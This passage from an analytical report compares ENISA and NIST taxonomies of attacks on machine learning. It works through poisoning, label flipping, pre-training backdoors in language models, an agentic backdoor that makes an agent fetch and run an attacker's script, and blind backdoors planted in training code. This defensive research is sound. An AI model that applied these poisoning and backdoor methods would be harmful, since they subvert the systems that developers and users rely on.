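| Failures or malfunctions | An asset works only partly or not at all | 15 | A supplier's service breaks down |
| Outages | Unexpected disruption or loss of quality in a service | 2 | A network goes down |
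| Disasters | A sudden accident or natural catastrophe | 2 | An earthquake destroys hardware |
| Legal | Legal action by third parties to prohibit something or obtain compensation | 9 | A data supplier breaks privacy law |

Almost half of the entries, 47 of 96, fall in the last five categories, which don't require an attacker. Some threats appear in more than one category. Corruption of data indexes, the small structures that make large collections quick to search, appears under nefarious activity, failures and, less obviously, legal threats. An attacker may corrupt an index, but it may also break because a system crashes or loses its connection while copying the index.

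Nothing in these lists is a capability in NIST's sense. ENISA uses the word "capabilities" for what AI systems, models and providers can do, not for what attackers can do. It comes closest to NIST's sense in the entry on label manipulation, which considers adversaries who "can only modify the training labels" and who have some or all knowledge of the target model. That entry specifies a power, a limit on it and the attacker's knowledge, but the annex doesn't do this systematically for other threats. The entry on data poisoning mentions only that an attacker may insert bad data through legitimate or illegitimate access.

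### The 2021 report

A year later ENISA published a shorter list of threats for project teams in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). The report describes six main threats and seven sub-threats, the weaknesses behind them and what to do about them. It draws on more than 200 documents and on interviews with the agency's expert group, and it leaves out threats to supporting infrastructure.

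| Threat | Sub-threats | Some vulnerabilities behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial examples (altered inputs) made with inside information about the model | No detection of abnormal inputs; attacker fully controls the inputs |
| Oracle, meaning probing a model with inputs and studying its outputs | None | Outputs give away too much about the model |
| Poisoning | Label modification | Use of uncontrolled data; no detection of poisoned samples |
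| Model or data disclosure | Data disclosure; model disclosure | Unprotected sensitive data in test environments |
| Compromise of application components | None | Use of vulnerable components anywhere in the supply chain |
| Failure or malfunction of the application | Human error; denial of service through bad or specially built inputs; failure to report an incident | Missing documentation; a contract with an insecure supplier |

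ENISA marks the stages of a ten-stage life cycle at which each threat can arise. Evasion and oracle attacks occur only at the last stage, monitoring, when the model is in use, while poisoning can occur at eight stages. ENISA notes that poisoning attacks are also called causative, the term Barreno and colleagues introduced, but its definition includes tampering with the model itself as well as with its data.

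ENISA restates the attacker's powers and knowledge as the defender's vulnerabilities. It lists "inputs totally controlled by the attacker" as a vulnerability to evasion, where NIST would credit an attacker with query access. It also lists "too much information available on the model", where an academic paper would assume a white-box attacker. This is practical because a team can often reduce its own vulnerabilities, but it works less well when the product depends on the supposed vulnerability. For example, an email assistant has to accept requests that its users write, and a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers.

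ENISA attaches one or more of 37 security controls to each vulnerability. Eleven are organisational, ten are technical and sixteen are specific to machine learning. If an attacker controls the inputs, defenders can modify them before the model processes them, for instance by adding random noise. If the outputs reveal too much, defenders can return only the predicted class and withhold the probability. If the labels come from an unreliable source, they can check how reliable the contributors are. A more conventional control is to give each person only the access their role requires. For example, ENISA says an end user who can submit inputs shouldn't be able to reach the model's configuration. In NIST's terms, this would mean granting query access without model control.

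ENISA acknowledges that these controls have limits. Attackers often need very little information, so hiding a model's probabilities may not stop them. Enlarging the training set dilutes poisoning that aims to make a model worse overall, but does less against a backdoor. Making a model easier to explain can also make it easier to fool. Researchers had not tested the controls specific to machine learning in a standard way, so a team had little basis for choosing between them.

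The 2021 taxonomy's annex of 40 common algorithms includes GPT-3, OpenAI's generative language model from 2020, but lists it under supervised learning and classification. Neither ENISA report has a threat entry for instructions hidden in text that a model retrieves.

### Later ENISA publications

ENISA later produced a multilayer framework for AI cybersecurity and two case studies, on medical image diagnosis and electricity demand forecasting. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* describes these as continuing the earlier work, and the framework as guidance on applying existing knowledge and good practice to AI. This suggests that they supplement the 2020 and 2021 taxonomies rather than replace them, although the framework may have changed individual entries.

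By contrast, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), published in July, is mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. It also lists model poisoning as something service providers must prepare for, and warns about attackers who get in through a trusted software update or an open-source component. ENISA's general Threat Landscape, published in September, covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026), and sorts them by conventional types such as denial of service and unauthorised access. It describes AI as a tool that criminals and states had adopted, "often in a supporting role", according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*.

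### From an asset to a capability

A reader who has ENISA's lists and needs NIST's capabilities can derive most of them with four steps:

1. Choose an asset and identify what it is in the system in question.
2. Work out what three kinds of contact with it would involve. Writing means changing what is already there. Reading means seeing it without changing it. Supplying means producing something that the organisation then takes in as part of the asset.
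3. Find out who could do each of these, starting with people who need no special access.
4. Match the result to a NIST capability. Writing and supplying usually correspond to one. Reading usually corresponds to knowledge, except in the case of query access. If nothing matches, keep the plain description.

In the email assistant, the user's mailbox is closest to ENISA's "raw data". Writing to it means editing or deleting stored messages, which requires access to the account or the mail server. Reading it means seeing private mail, which is more likely to be an attacker's goal than a means. Supplying part of it is easiest, because anyone with the address can send the user an email. The assistant may then place that email in the model's context. This is resource control, NIST's term for power over documents or web pages that a generative model reads at runtime, and it makes indirect prompt injection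 possible.

The same steps give these results for other assets in the assistant.

| ENISA asset | In the email assistant | Writing | Reading | Supplying | Nearest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that the model's developer gathered | Alter the stored collection | Learn what the model trained on | Publish a page that the developer later collects | Training data control |
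| Model parameters | The language model's weights | Overwrite them | Copy them | Offer a doctored model that the seller adopts | Model control |
| Libraries | Open-source code that trains or runs the model | Change the installed copy | Look for flaws | Publish a malicious package | Source code control, on the predictive list only |
| Data indexes | The index that finds relevant emails | Remove a message from search results | Infer which messages exist | Send mail that the software indexes | Resource control, in part |
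| Access control lists | Rules on whose mail the assistant may open | Give it another mailbox | Find out which mailboxes it can open | Get a new group added to one that has access | None |

The last two rows go beyond NIST's lists. Somebody who removes a message from the index changes what the model reads without altering any document. The access control row follows a threat that ENISA describes, in which administrators nest user groups inside other groups until it is hard to tell who has inherited which permissions. An attacker who can read an index may also infer that hidden items exist by timing how long it takes to reach public items before and after inserting them.

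ENISA's annex lists "affected assets" for every threat, but these are not always the assets that an attacker touches. For backdoors planted in training sets, it lists data, which the attacker alters. For data poisoning, it lists processes, environment/tools and models but not data, although the attacker puts false samples into the training or validation set. The annex seems to list what the attacker touches in the first case and what the attack harms in the second, so a reader has to use the description of the threat to identify what the attacker touches.

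ENISA's asset list also predates assistants of this kind. It has no entries for the system prompt, the user's requests or the model's replies, so a company would have to add all three. The last two are needed to describe query access, in which an attacker supplies a request and reads the reply.

### What assets catch and what they miss

Because ENISA counts people as assets, an organisation using its list has to consider them. The equivalent of write access to a person is the ability to persuade, bribe or deceive them. A data scientist with a grievance, or a contractor who rates the model's responses, could do a great deal of damage, and neither NIST list has an entry for influence over such people. A list of attacker powers would include only the power they handed over, such as control of training data, so a company could miss how an outsider got it.

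Accidents are the larger gap in taxonomies of attackers. Suppose an engineer at the assistant's seller connects the wrong index, and one customer's assistant starts to quote another customer's mail. A taxonomy of attackers has no place for this event because nobody attacked anything, but ENISA has an entry for misconfiguration by designers and developers. Some of ENISA's other entries are threats only in a loose sense. One is vendor lock-in, or dependence on one supplier without a realistic alternative, which ENISA concedes isn't necessarily a cybersecurity threat. A seller whose whole product runs on one developer's model would still want to consider it.

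An asset list cannot show how much of an asset an attacker controls. ENISA's list has the same entry for an attacker who inserts three messages into a spam filter's training data and one who inserts three million. The amount matters a great deal, as StingRay's uneven results against the breach predictor showed.

ENISA's categories also leave out limits on what an attacker can do. For example, the label limit describes an attacker who can add samples but cannot choose their labels. The categories can be used to record that an attacker tampered with labels, but not that an attacker is unable to. Someone assessing a clean-label attack would find the right asset, the labeled data set, but nothing showing that the attacker has to work around the people who label it.

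ENISA's scheme can also obscure attacks that combine several powers. In one of its examples, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" to the training data of a surveillance system. Later the attacker walks past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and no alarm sounds. The attacker must control a training image and its label, and later what the camera sees. The annex records an impact on integrity and one affected asset, data. The description makes the combination clear, but anyone who sorts or filters the entries by asset will not see it.

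### Which to use

Listing assets helps an organisation because somebody is already responsible for them. The seller of the email assistant can find out who runs the index and who approves changes to the model, and ENISA intended its model of the life cycle to help with assigning owners. The 2021 controls include adding machine learning applications to the company's ordinary inventory of assets. The company doesn't have to guess what an attacker might think of, and it can use the same inventory to plan for crashes and floods. But the lists are long, with 72 assets and 74 threats, and they don't rank which threat actors are likely to attack, so a small company could spend months on entries that will never matter to it. ENISA called the mapping of assets an ongoing task that would need time to mature.

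Researchers, by contrast, need to specify what the attacker can do. Reporting that a defence stops 90% of attacks means little unless readers know what the attackers could do, and "the training data was at risk" doesn't tell them. If a paper lists the attacker's capabilities and their limits, another team can repeat the experiment or test the defence against a slightly stronger attacker. But a list of capabilities covers only the attackers its writers had in mind. A company that checked its assistant against only the four generative capabilities would not be prompted to check its libraries or the permissions on its customers' mailboxes.

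The seller will probably need the inventory first. If it shows that an outside contractor can write to the search index, ENISA's entry on corrupted indexes is enough to justify restricting that access. To find out how much harm the contractor could do in the meantime, the seller's testers have to decide whether the contractor can delete entries or only add them, how many changes would go unnoticed, and whether the contractor can read the messages behind the entries. Different answers would lead to different tests and probably different results, even though the asset is the same.

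## Control of training data and labels

An attacker with access to the training data may be able to add, edit or relabel samples, or do only one of these. In NIST's list for predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues cover this with two capabilities. Training data control is the power to take over a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Label limit describes an attacker who "does not control the labels of training samples".

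### A capability that takes something away

Five of the six capabilities let an attacker do more, but the label limit restricts what the attacker can do. Let lab(x) be the label that the mail provider's customers would give to message x. An attacker with only training data control can add any pair (x, y) to the spam filter's training data. Under the label limit, the attacker still chooses x but can add only the pair (x, lab(x)).

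The six entries are therefore not independent. They have 64 possible combinations, but 16 of those include the label limit without training data control, which leaves no poisoned samples for the limit to restrict. The number of capabilities is also a bad measure of an attacker's strength, since an attacker with both training data control and the label limit is weaker than one with training data control only.

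NIST probably keeps the entry because it describes a common situation. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-collection platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label.

NIST's list of attacker capabilities has no entry for an attacker who can change labels but not samples, such as an employee who labels messages for a mail provider. This attack is called label flipping, but NIST uses the term loosely. Its glossary restricts the attacker to changing labels, while its main text describes an attacker who generates examples with wrong labels, which also requires control of the samples.

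### Inserting, editing and relabeling

These differences matter a lot in the six-word spam filter example, where the rival has to raise the score of a customer's message containing "thanks", "meeting" and "agenda" from −9 to above zero.

| What the rival can do to the training data | Effect of one change on the target's score | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send mail with all three words that customers will report as spam | +3 | 4 |
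| Add a message and choose its label | +3 | 4 |
| Delete a legitimate message that contains all three words | +3 | 4 |
| Relabel such a message as spam | +6 | 2 |

Relabeling counts double because it removes a message from one side and adds it to the other. Choosing the label of a new message doesn't reduce the number of messages needed, but it makes each one easier to write. If the rival can choose labels, it can add copies of the customer's own message marked as spam. Under the label limit, each message has to be one that people would report, such as an advertisement containing the three words.

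NIST combines injection and modification, while Papernot and colleagues separate them. When Papernot and colleagues review actual attacks, they instead divide them into label manipulation, where the attacker changes only labels, and input manipulation, where the attacker corrupts the samples "in addition to" the labels. This division has no separate category for an attacker who controls samples but not labels, the one case that NIST singles out.

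The taxonomies also classify attacks by where in the process the attacker gets in. An attacker who can't reach the processed data has to poison it earlier, as Roberto Perdisci and co-authors did in an attack on Polygraph, a tool that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. They added noise to the worms' traffic, so Polygraph learned patterns unrelated to how the worms behaved.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks on security products and grades an attacker's access to the training set as none, read, add or modify. Modification can cover all features or only some, and the label counts as a feature. Label flipping is therefore a narrow form of modification, although it was the most efficient option in the paper's example.

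The most detailed scheme is in a survey of poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022). It describes capability by the attacker's influence on the learning setting and by the changes the attacker can make to the data. There are three settings:

- In training from scratch, the victim collects data from outside sources and trains a new model on it.
- In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a model that turns each input into a list of features, and trains only a final classifier on top of it with the collected data.
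- In outsourced training, the victim hands over a dataset and gets back a model, so the attacker controls the whole procedure.

A customer who outsources training will normally check the model's accuracy on separate data, and so would notice an attack that makes the model worse at everything. Cinà and colleagues therefore consider such attacks infeasible when training is outsourced, unless they do some other damage, such as slowing the model down.

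The survey records whether the attacker alters labels, samples or both, and the percentage p of the training set involved. Its table of attacks groups p as up to 10%, up to 30%, or more than 30%.

| Framework | Samples but not labels | Labels but not samples | Both | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, predictive AI | Training data control with the label limit | No entry | Training data control | "A subset" |
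| Papernot and colleagues | No separate entry | Label manipulation | Input manipulation | No categories |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Modify some features | Modify the label | Add, or modify all features | No categories |
| Cinà and colleagues | Clean-label poisoning | Label-flip poisoning | Attacks that optimise poisoned samples and may set their labels | Three bands for p |

### The bound on β

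Early theory expressed the attacker's power as a fraction of the data. Papernot and colleagues recount a result by Michael Kearns and co-authors about an attacker who can modify each training sample with probability β. In a large dataset, this amounts to controlling a fraction β of it. For any learning algorithm to guarantee an error rate of ε, β must satisfy

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, meaning 90% accuracy, the attacker's share can be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

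A spam filter example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose newsletters are 10% of all mail, and the rest of the mail gives no evidence of whether they are spam. Among 1,000 honest training messages there are 100 newsletters, all marked legitimate. An attacker adds 100 newsletters marked as spam, which is 9.1% of the new total of 1,100 messages. The training data now contains 100 newsletters with each label. It would look the same if newsletters really were spam and the attacker had marked 100 as legitimate. No algorithm can tell these cases apart, so any algorithm must misclassify newsletters in at least one of them, giving an error rate of 10%. In general, the attacker's share of the training data, β, has to match the share that is honest mail of the disputed kind, (1 − β)ε, and setting the two equal gives the bound.

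The attack depends on controlling labels. Under the label limit, customers would mark the extra newsletters as legitimate, which would help the filter. The attack also depends on outnumbering the honest data, so if there is twice as much honest mail, the attacker needs twice as many newsletters.

The bound describes the worst case. Above it, no algorithm can guarantee 90% accuracy, though a particular algorithm may still reach that accuracy if the attack is poorly designed. An algorithm may also fail well below the bound.

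### Label flipping on support vector machines

Battista Biggio and co-authors tested a weaker attacker, who can only flip labels, on support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on only some of the training points. According to Papernot and colleagues, flipping about 40% of the labels at random was enough to degrade the classifier. Flipping about 30% degraded it about as much when the attacker started with points that the model classified confidently.

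Both figures are far above 9.1%, though they aren't strictly comparable with it because the experiments didn't measure the quantity in the theorem. One reason for the gap is that a label flipper can only relabel existing samples and can't add new ones of a disputed kind of message. Random flipping is also very inefficient. With two classes, flipping half the labels at random would leave them with no information, so flipping 40% comes close to making them useless.

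Choosing the labels well takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own training run, as in the spam filter example. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method, so researchers have used approximations. Papernot and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to problems with more than two classes, where a random wrong label may do less damage.

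Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim can usually detect an attack on availability by monitoring ordinary measures such as accuracy, because the whole model gets worse. An attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake needs much less data and leaves those measures almost unchanged.

### Poisoning without touching the labels

An attacker who controls labels can easily make a model misclassify a particular target by adding several similar samples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers therefore mostly study targeted poisoning in which the attacker does not control labels, because that attack is harder and needs more ingenuity.

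One common technique is feature collision, which exploits the difference between what people see and what the model computes:

1. The attacker picks a target, such as a photo of a dog that the model should classify as a fish.
2. The attacker takes a real photo of a fish and changes its pixels very slightly, until the model's internal features for it are close to those of the dog.
3. A person labeling the photo sees a fish and correctly marks it as one.
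4. In training, the model learns to put that region of its feature space in the fish class, and the dog goes with it.

This works best when the victim fine-tunes a downloaded model and leaves its features fixed, because an attacker with the same model can compute the features in advance. StingRay, a clean-label attack by Suciu and colleagues, used a related method.

In BadNets, a 2017 backdoor attack, Tianyu Gu and co-authors put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers planted backdoors without changing labels. Vassilev and colleagues observe that these clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker. Checking the labels doesn't help against them, because the labels are correct.

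### Who supplies the answers for a language model

NIST's 2025 list for generative AI keeps training data control but omits the label limit, and NIST doesn't explain why. Its definition of the label limit mentions supervised learning, and pre-training, which uses most of the data, isn't supervised in the usual sense. But the glossary describes fine-tuning as often supervised, so by NIST's definitions the label limit could apply there. Whether an attacker can control an example's content but not its target answer depends on the training stage.

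| Stage | One sample | Target answer | Who might control the content but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A document | The next token, at every position | Almost nobody, except in mixed documents |
| Instruction data | A request and a response | The response | A user whose requests the developer collects and whose answers staff write |
| Human preference data | A request and two or more responses | The rater's choice | A user who writes the request but doesn't rate the responses |

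In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token from the text before it, so the next token is the label. A page of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 training examples, and someone who writes the whole page chooses all of their labels. The limit on label control does not restrict such an attacker.

Pages with several authors and collections of captioned images are partial exceptions. Someone who posts a question on a forum controls the question but not the reply, much as a spammer controls an email but not the label customers give it. If an image dataset is a fixed list of captions and web addresses, someone who takes over an address can replace the image but not its caption.

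Vassilev and colleagues explain that publishers may distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that attackers can buy some of the domains and change what they serve. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, at about $60. The publisher can list a cryptographic hash of each file so that anyone who downloads it can check that it hasn't changed, but this won't catch a file that was already malicious when the publisher first recorded it.

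In instruction data, the request and the response often come from different people, so an attacker may control the request, the response or both. A contributor to a public dataset may write both. A user whose requests the developer collects writes only the request, and a contractor who answers requests chosen by someone else writes only the response.

In preference data, the label is the rater's choice between responses, which a dishonest rater can flip without writing any text. This affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned preference data to plant a backdoor that Vassilev and colleagues describe as a universal jailbreak, a word or phrase that works with any request.

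### Poisoned instructions

A study by researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, which is a British research centre, includes one of the more systematic experiments on instruction data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model from Meta, on a mixture of three kinds of example:

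- ordinary requests with helpful answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- the poison, harmful requests that contained a trigger, followed by answers that complied.

The team kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, varied the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and measured how often the finished model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. The compliance rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in ordinary data made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase. The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

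This attacker controls the responses as well as the requests, and the attack requires both. If the attacker could only submit harmful requests containing the trigger, the people writing the responses would refuse them, and the model would learn to refuse requests with the trigger. If a developer uses outsiders' requests but has its own staff write the responses, the label limit applies to those outsiders, although they may still find a clean-label attack.

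Other researchers had found that a small number of poisoned examples was enough, but they had not varied the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Alexander Wan and co-authors, in which 100 poisoned instruction examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, reviews such attacks and says that their success often depends on a small number of poisoned examples, in many cases under 1% of the data.

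### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning pre-training data had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would soon need to control an implausible number of pages. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

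Every poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger, a kind of denial of service. To test this, the team gave the models 300 document openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

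The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team also tested a backdoor on a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more of these samples when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because the model must take a certain number of training steps that include poisoned data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

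These results don't show that 250 documents are enough for any attack on any model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is a much simpler aim than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues express similar reservations, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant.

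### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data in the later stages of training (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

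One of the two triggers compared was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a computer at Anthropic without the attacker putting it there.

The poison also came in two styles. Demonstrations were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as notes on a software change, that mentioned the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

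The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent, trained at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Declarations, rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Demonstrations, file path | – | – | 3.2% |
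| Demonstrations, rare characters | – | – | 0.0% |

The attack looks stronger with 32 attempts than with one, but Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Declarations also succeed, which makes the idea of a label even less useful for pre-training. In a demonstration, the trigger is the question and the command is the answer, so a filter could look for suspicious pairs. A declaration contains no such pair, and the model seems to learn a fact from it and later act on that fact. Wassim Bouaziz and co-authors went further. As Souly and colleagues describe it, they made models learn responses to specific prompts that never appeared in the training text, so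 an attacker can choose the answer without writing it into the data.

The attack succeeded much less often with less poisoned data. For the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and rare characters, Hu and colleagues recorded success rates of 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). These runs used a single random seed, and chance clearly matters, since the same set-up at 0.1% averaged only 10.5% over three seeds. The small rise at the lowest rate is probably noise.

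### A fraction or a count?

Together, the two pre-training studies don't settle whether the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their fraction of the corpus. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed, so lowering the poisoning rate lowered the count by the same factor. They found that larger models were more vulnerable, which is compatible with a fixed count being enough but doesn't test that possibility. Souly and colleagues varied the count and the fraction separately, and in their experiments the count mattered and the fraction hardly did.

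An attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data can be harmless to a small model but succeed against a larger one trained on more text. Suppose a developer assumes that an attacker will control at most 0.001% of its training text. For the 600-million-parameter model, that is 120,000 tokens, or about 71 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used, which is fewer than the 100 that failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is about 1,550 documents, six times as many as the attack needed.

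The bound on β may use a fraction because the newsletter attacker has to compete with honest newsletters, and more honest data means more competition. Honest documents usually never contain a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoor attacker may face no such competition. If this explanation is right, the fraction of the data that the attacker controls matters when the attacker wants to change how the model treats ordinary inputs, and the number of documents matters when the attacker adds a behaviour for inputs that hardly occur. The "anthropic" file paths are an intermediate case, since such paths can occur in honest text, and it would be useful to know whether a larger corpus weakens that attack.

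The size of a poisoning attack also depends on the unit used to measure it. The agent experiment used ten times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish attack (2,500 compared with 250), but the total number of tokens was similar (about 500,000 compared with 420,000). The evidence on training batches suggests that the number of learning steps that include poison may matter as well.

NIST's definition gives neither the number of poisoned documents nor the fraction of the corpus they make up. A description of a backdoor attacker should give the number of poisoned documents, their length and the size of the whole corpus, so that readers can work out the fraction. For an attack on overall accuracy, the fraction is more informative than the number.

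The choice also changes which people a developer should worry about. If the result holds at larger scales, an outsider who can plant 250 web pages has the same power over a large model as over a small one. But a contractor who writes 2% of a developer's instruction data supplies 20 of 1,000 examples, or 2,000 of 100,000. If the count decides whether a backdoor works, that contractor becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows, even though their share stays the same.

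## Control of the model and of the source code

An attacker who can edit a model's parameters, or the code that computes them, doesn't have to rely on the victim's training run to turn poisoned data into changed parameters. In their list for predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues treat these as two capabilities. Model control lets an attacker take over a model's parameters, either by planting a trigger in the model or by sending malicious updates in federated learning, in which many clients train one model jointly. Source code control lets an attacker modify the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and any third-party libraries.

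The random number generator is a target because training depends on chance in several places. One is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a neural network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates this choice to make a model worse at particular classes, without changing the samples, the labels or the loss function.

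### One backdoor, two routes

The six-word spam filter shows why it helps to separate the two capabilities. Suppose its vocabulary has a seventh word, "zephyr", which almost never occurs in mail and so has a weight of 0. A message can score at most 10, by containing "pills", "free" and "order" together. If "zephyr" had a weight of −10, no message containing it could score above zero, so the filter would pass every such message.

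An employee who can write to the weights file can make that change in a moment. But if the provider retrains the filter every Friday, the training code recomputes all the weights from the marked messages, so the weight returns to 0 and the backdoor disappears.

An attacker who can edit the training code could add a few lines that generate ten messages during training, each containing only "zephyr" and marked as legitimate. Every Friday, the filter's rule, spam count minus legitimate count, then gives the word a weight of −10. Nobody will find these messages in the training data, because they exist only while the code runs. If the code belongs to a shared library, everyone who trains a filter with it gets the backdoor too.

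This attacker may never see the filter's weights and so can't know that ten messages are enough. But the code can read them, so the attacker can write code that adds up the positive weights and invents that many messages.

A cruder version of the code would be easy to notice because the filter would pass all mail. Suppose the code copied every real message, added "zephyr" to the copy and marked the copy as legitimate. The weight of a word that appears in S spam messages and L legitimate ones would fall from S − L to S − L − (S + L) = −2L, so no word would have a positive weight.

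### A backdoor in the loss computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, built an attack of this kind for neural networks. They altered the part of the training code that computes the loss. Their attacker cannot modify the training data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model, which is why they call the attack blind. It works like this:

1. The code receives some of the victim's real samples and computes the ordinary loss.
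2. It makes poisoned training inputs on the fly, for instance by adding a trigger to the real ones, and gives them the output that the attacker wants.
3. It computes a second loss on the poisoned inputs.
4. It combines the two losses into one number and returns that to the rest of the program, which adjusts the parameters as usual.

If t(x) is sample x with the trigger added and y* is the attacker's chosen output, the training run minimises something like

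a · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + b · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ); θ), y* )

The first half is the ordinary training formula. If b is too large compared with a, the model gets worse at its main task and the victim notices. If b is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. A blind attacker can't see the results and try different values, so the code has to balance the two aims itself, using multi-objective optimization, a family of methods for pursuing several goals at once. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that the attacker can also add a third term, which trains the model to get past defences.

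Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors that a single pixel or a physical feature could trigger in models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Another backdoor switched a model to a covert task that violated people's privacy, such as identifying the people in a photograph instead of counting them. Others required no change to the input when the model was in use.

An attacker who plants one of those last backdoors by editing the loss computation may not need to control the training data or the testing data. This conflicts with NIST's taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both. They do recognise source code control as another way to plant a backdoor, "particularly when training is outsourced to a more powerful entity". But the blind attack also works on organisations that keep training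 in-house. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that many industries typically train on their own premises with private data, which protects them from an outsider who needs access to the data or the training machines. They are still exposed to malicious code in a library they install.

The attack depends on nobody noticing the altered code. *Deep Learning Backdoors* considers this realistic, because machine learning codebases contain tens of thousands of blocks of code and mostly lack correctness tests. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* also calls the loss computation hard to audit in practice, and ranks code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims. Vassilev and colleagues note, however, that people can often audit open-source software in a way that they can't audit a model's weights. Both views could be right, since people may not audit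 code even when they can.

### Logic corruption covers too much and too little

Papernot and colleagues put this whole area under logic corruption and say that anyone who can alter the learning algorithm "thus controls the model itself". The blind attacker is a counterexample, at least in NIST's sense of control, because this attacker chooses what the model will do when the trigger appears but cannot read the parameters, set them directly or even find out whether the attack worked.

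An employee with access to the weights file has complete control of the parameters but no influence on the algorithm. Papernot and colleagues have no obvious category for this person, because the attackers they describe cannot alter a finished model.

Biggio and Roli's formula lets the attacker change only data, so it covers neither control of the model nor control of the source code. It could easily be extended to let the attacker choose the learning algorithm f and the parameters w as well. But an attacker who can set w freely can train any model and install it, so there would be little left to calculate.

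The practical benefit of NIST's split is that the two attackers call for different precautions.

| | Can write to the weights | Can write to the training code |
|---|---|---|
| How long a change lasts | Until the next full retraining | Until somebody replaces the code |
| Who gets the altered model | Users of that one model | Users of every model trained with the code |
| What the attacker must know | Enough about the model to choose new values | Possibly nothing about the model or the data |
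| A check that can catch it | Comparing the file's hash with the one recorded after training | Comparing the code with a reviewed copy |

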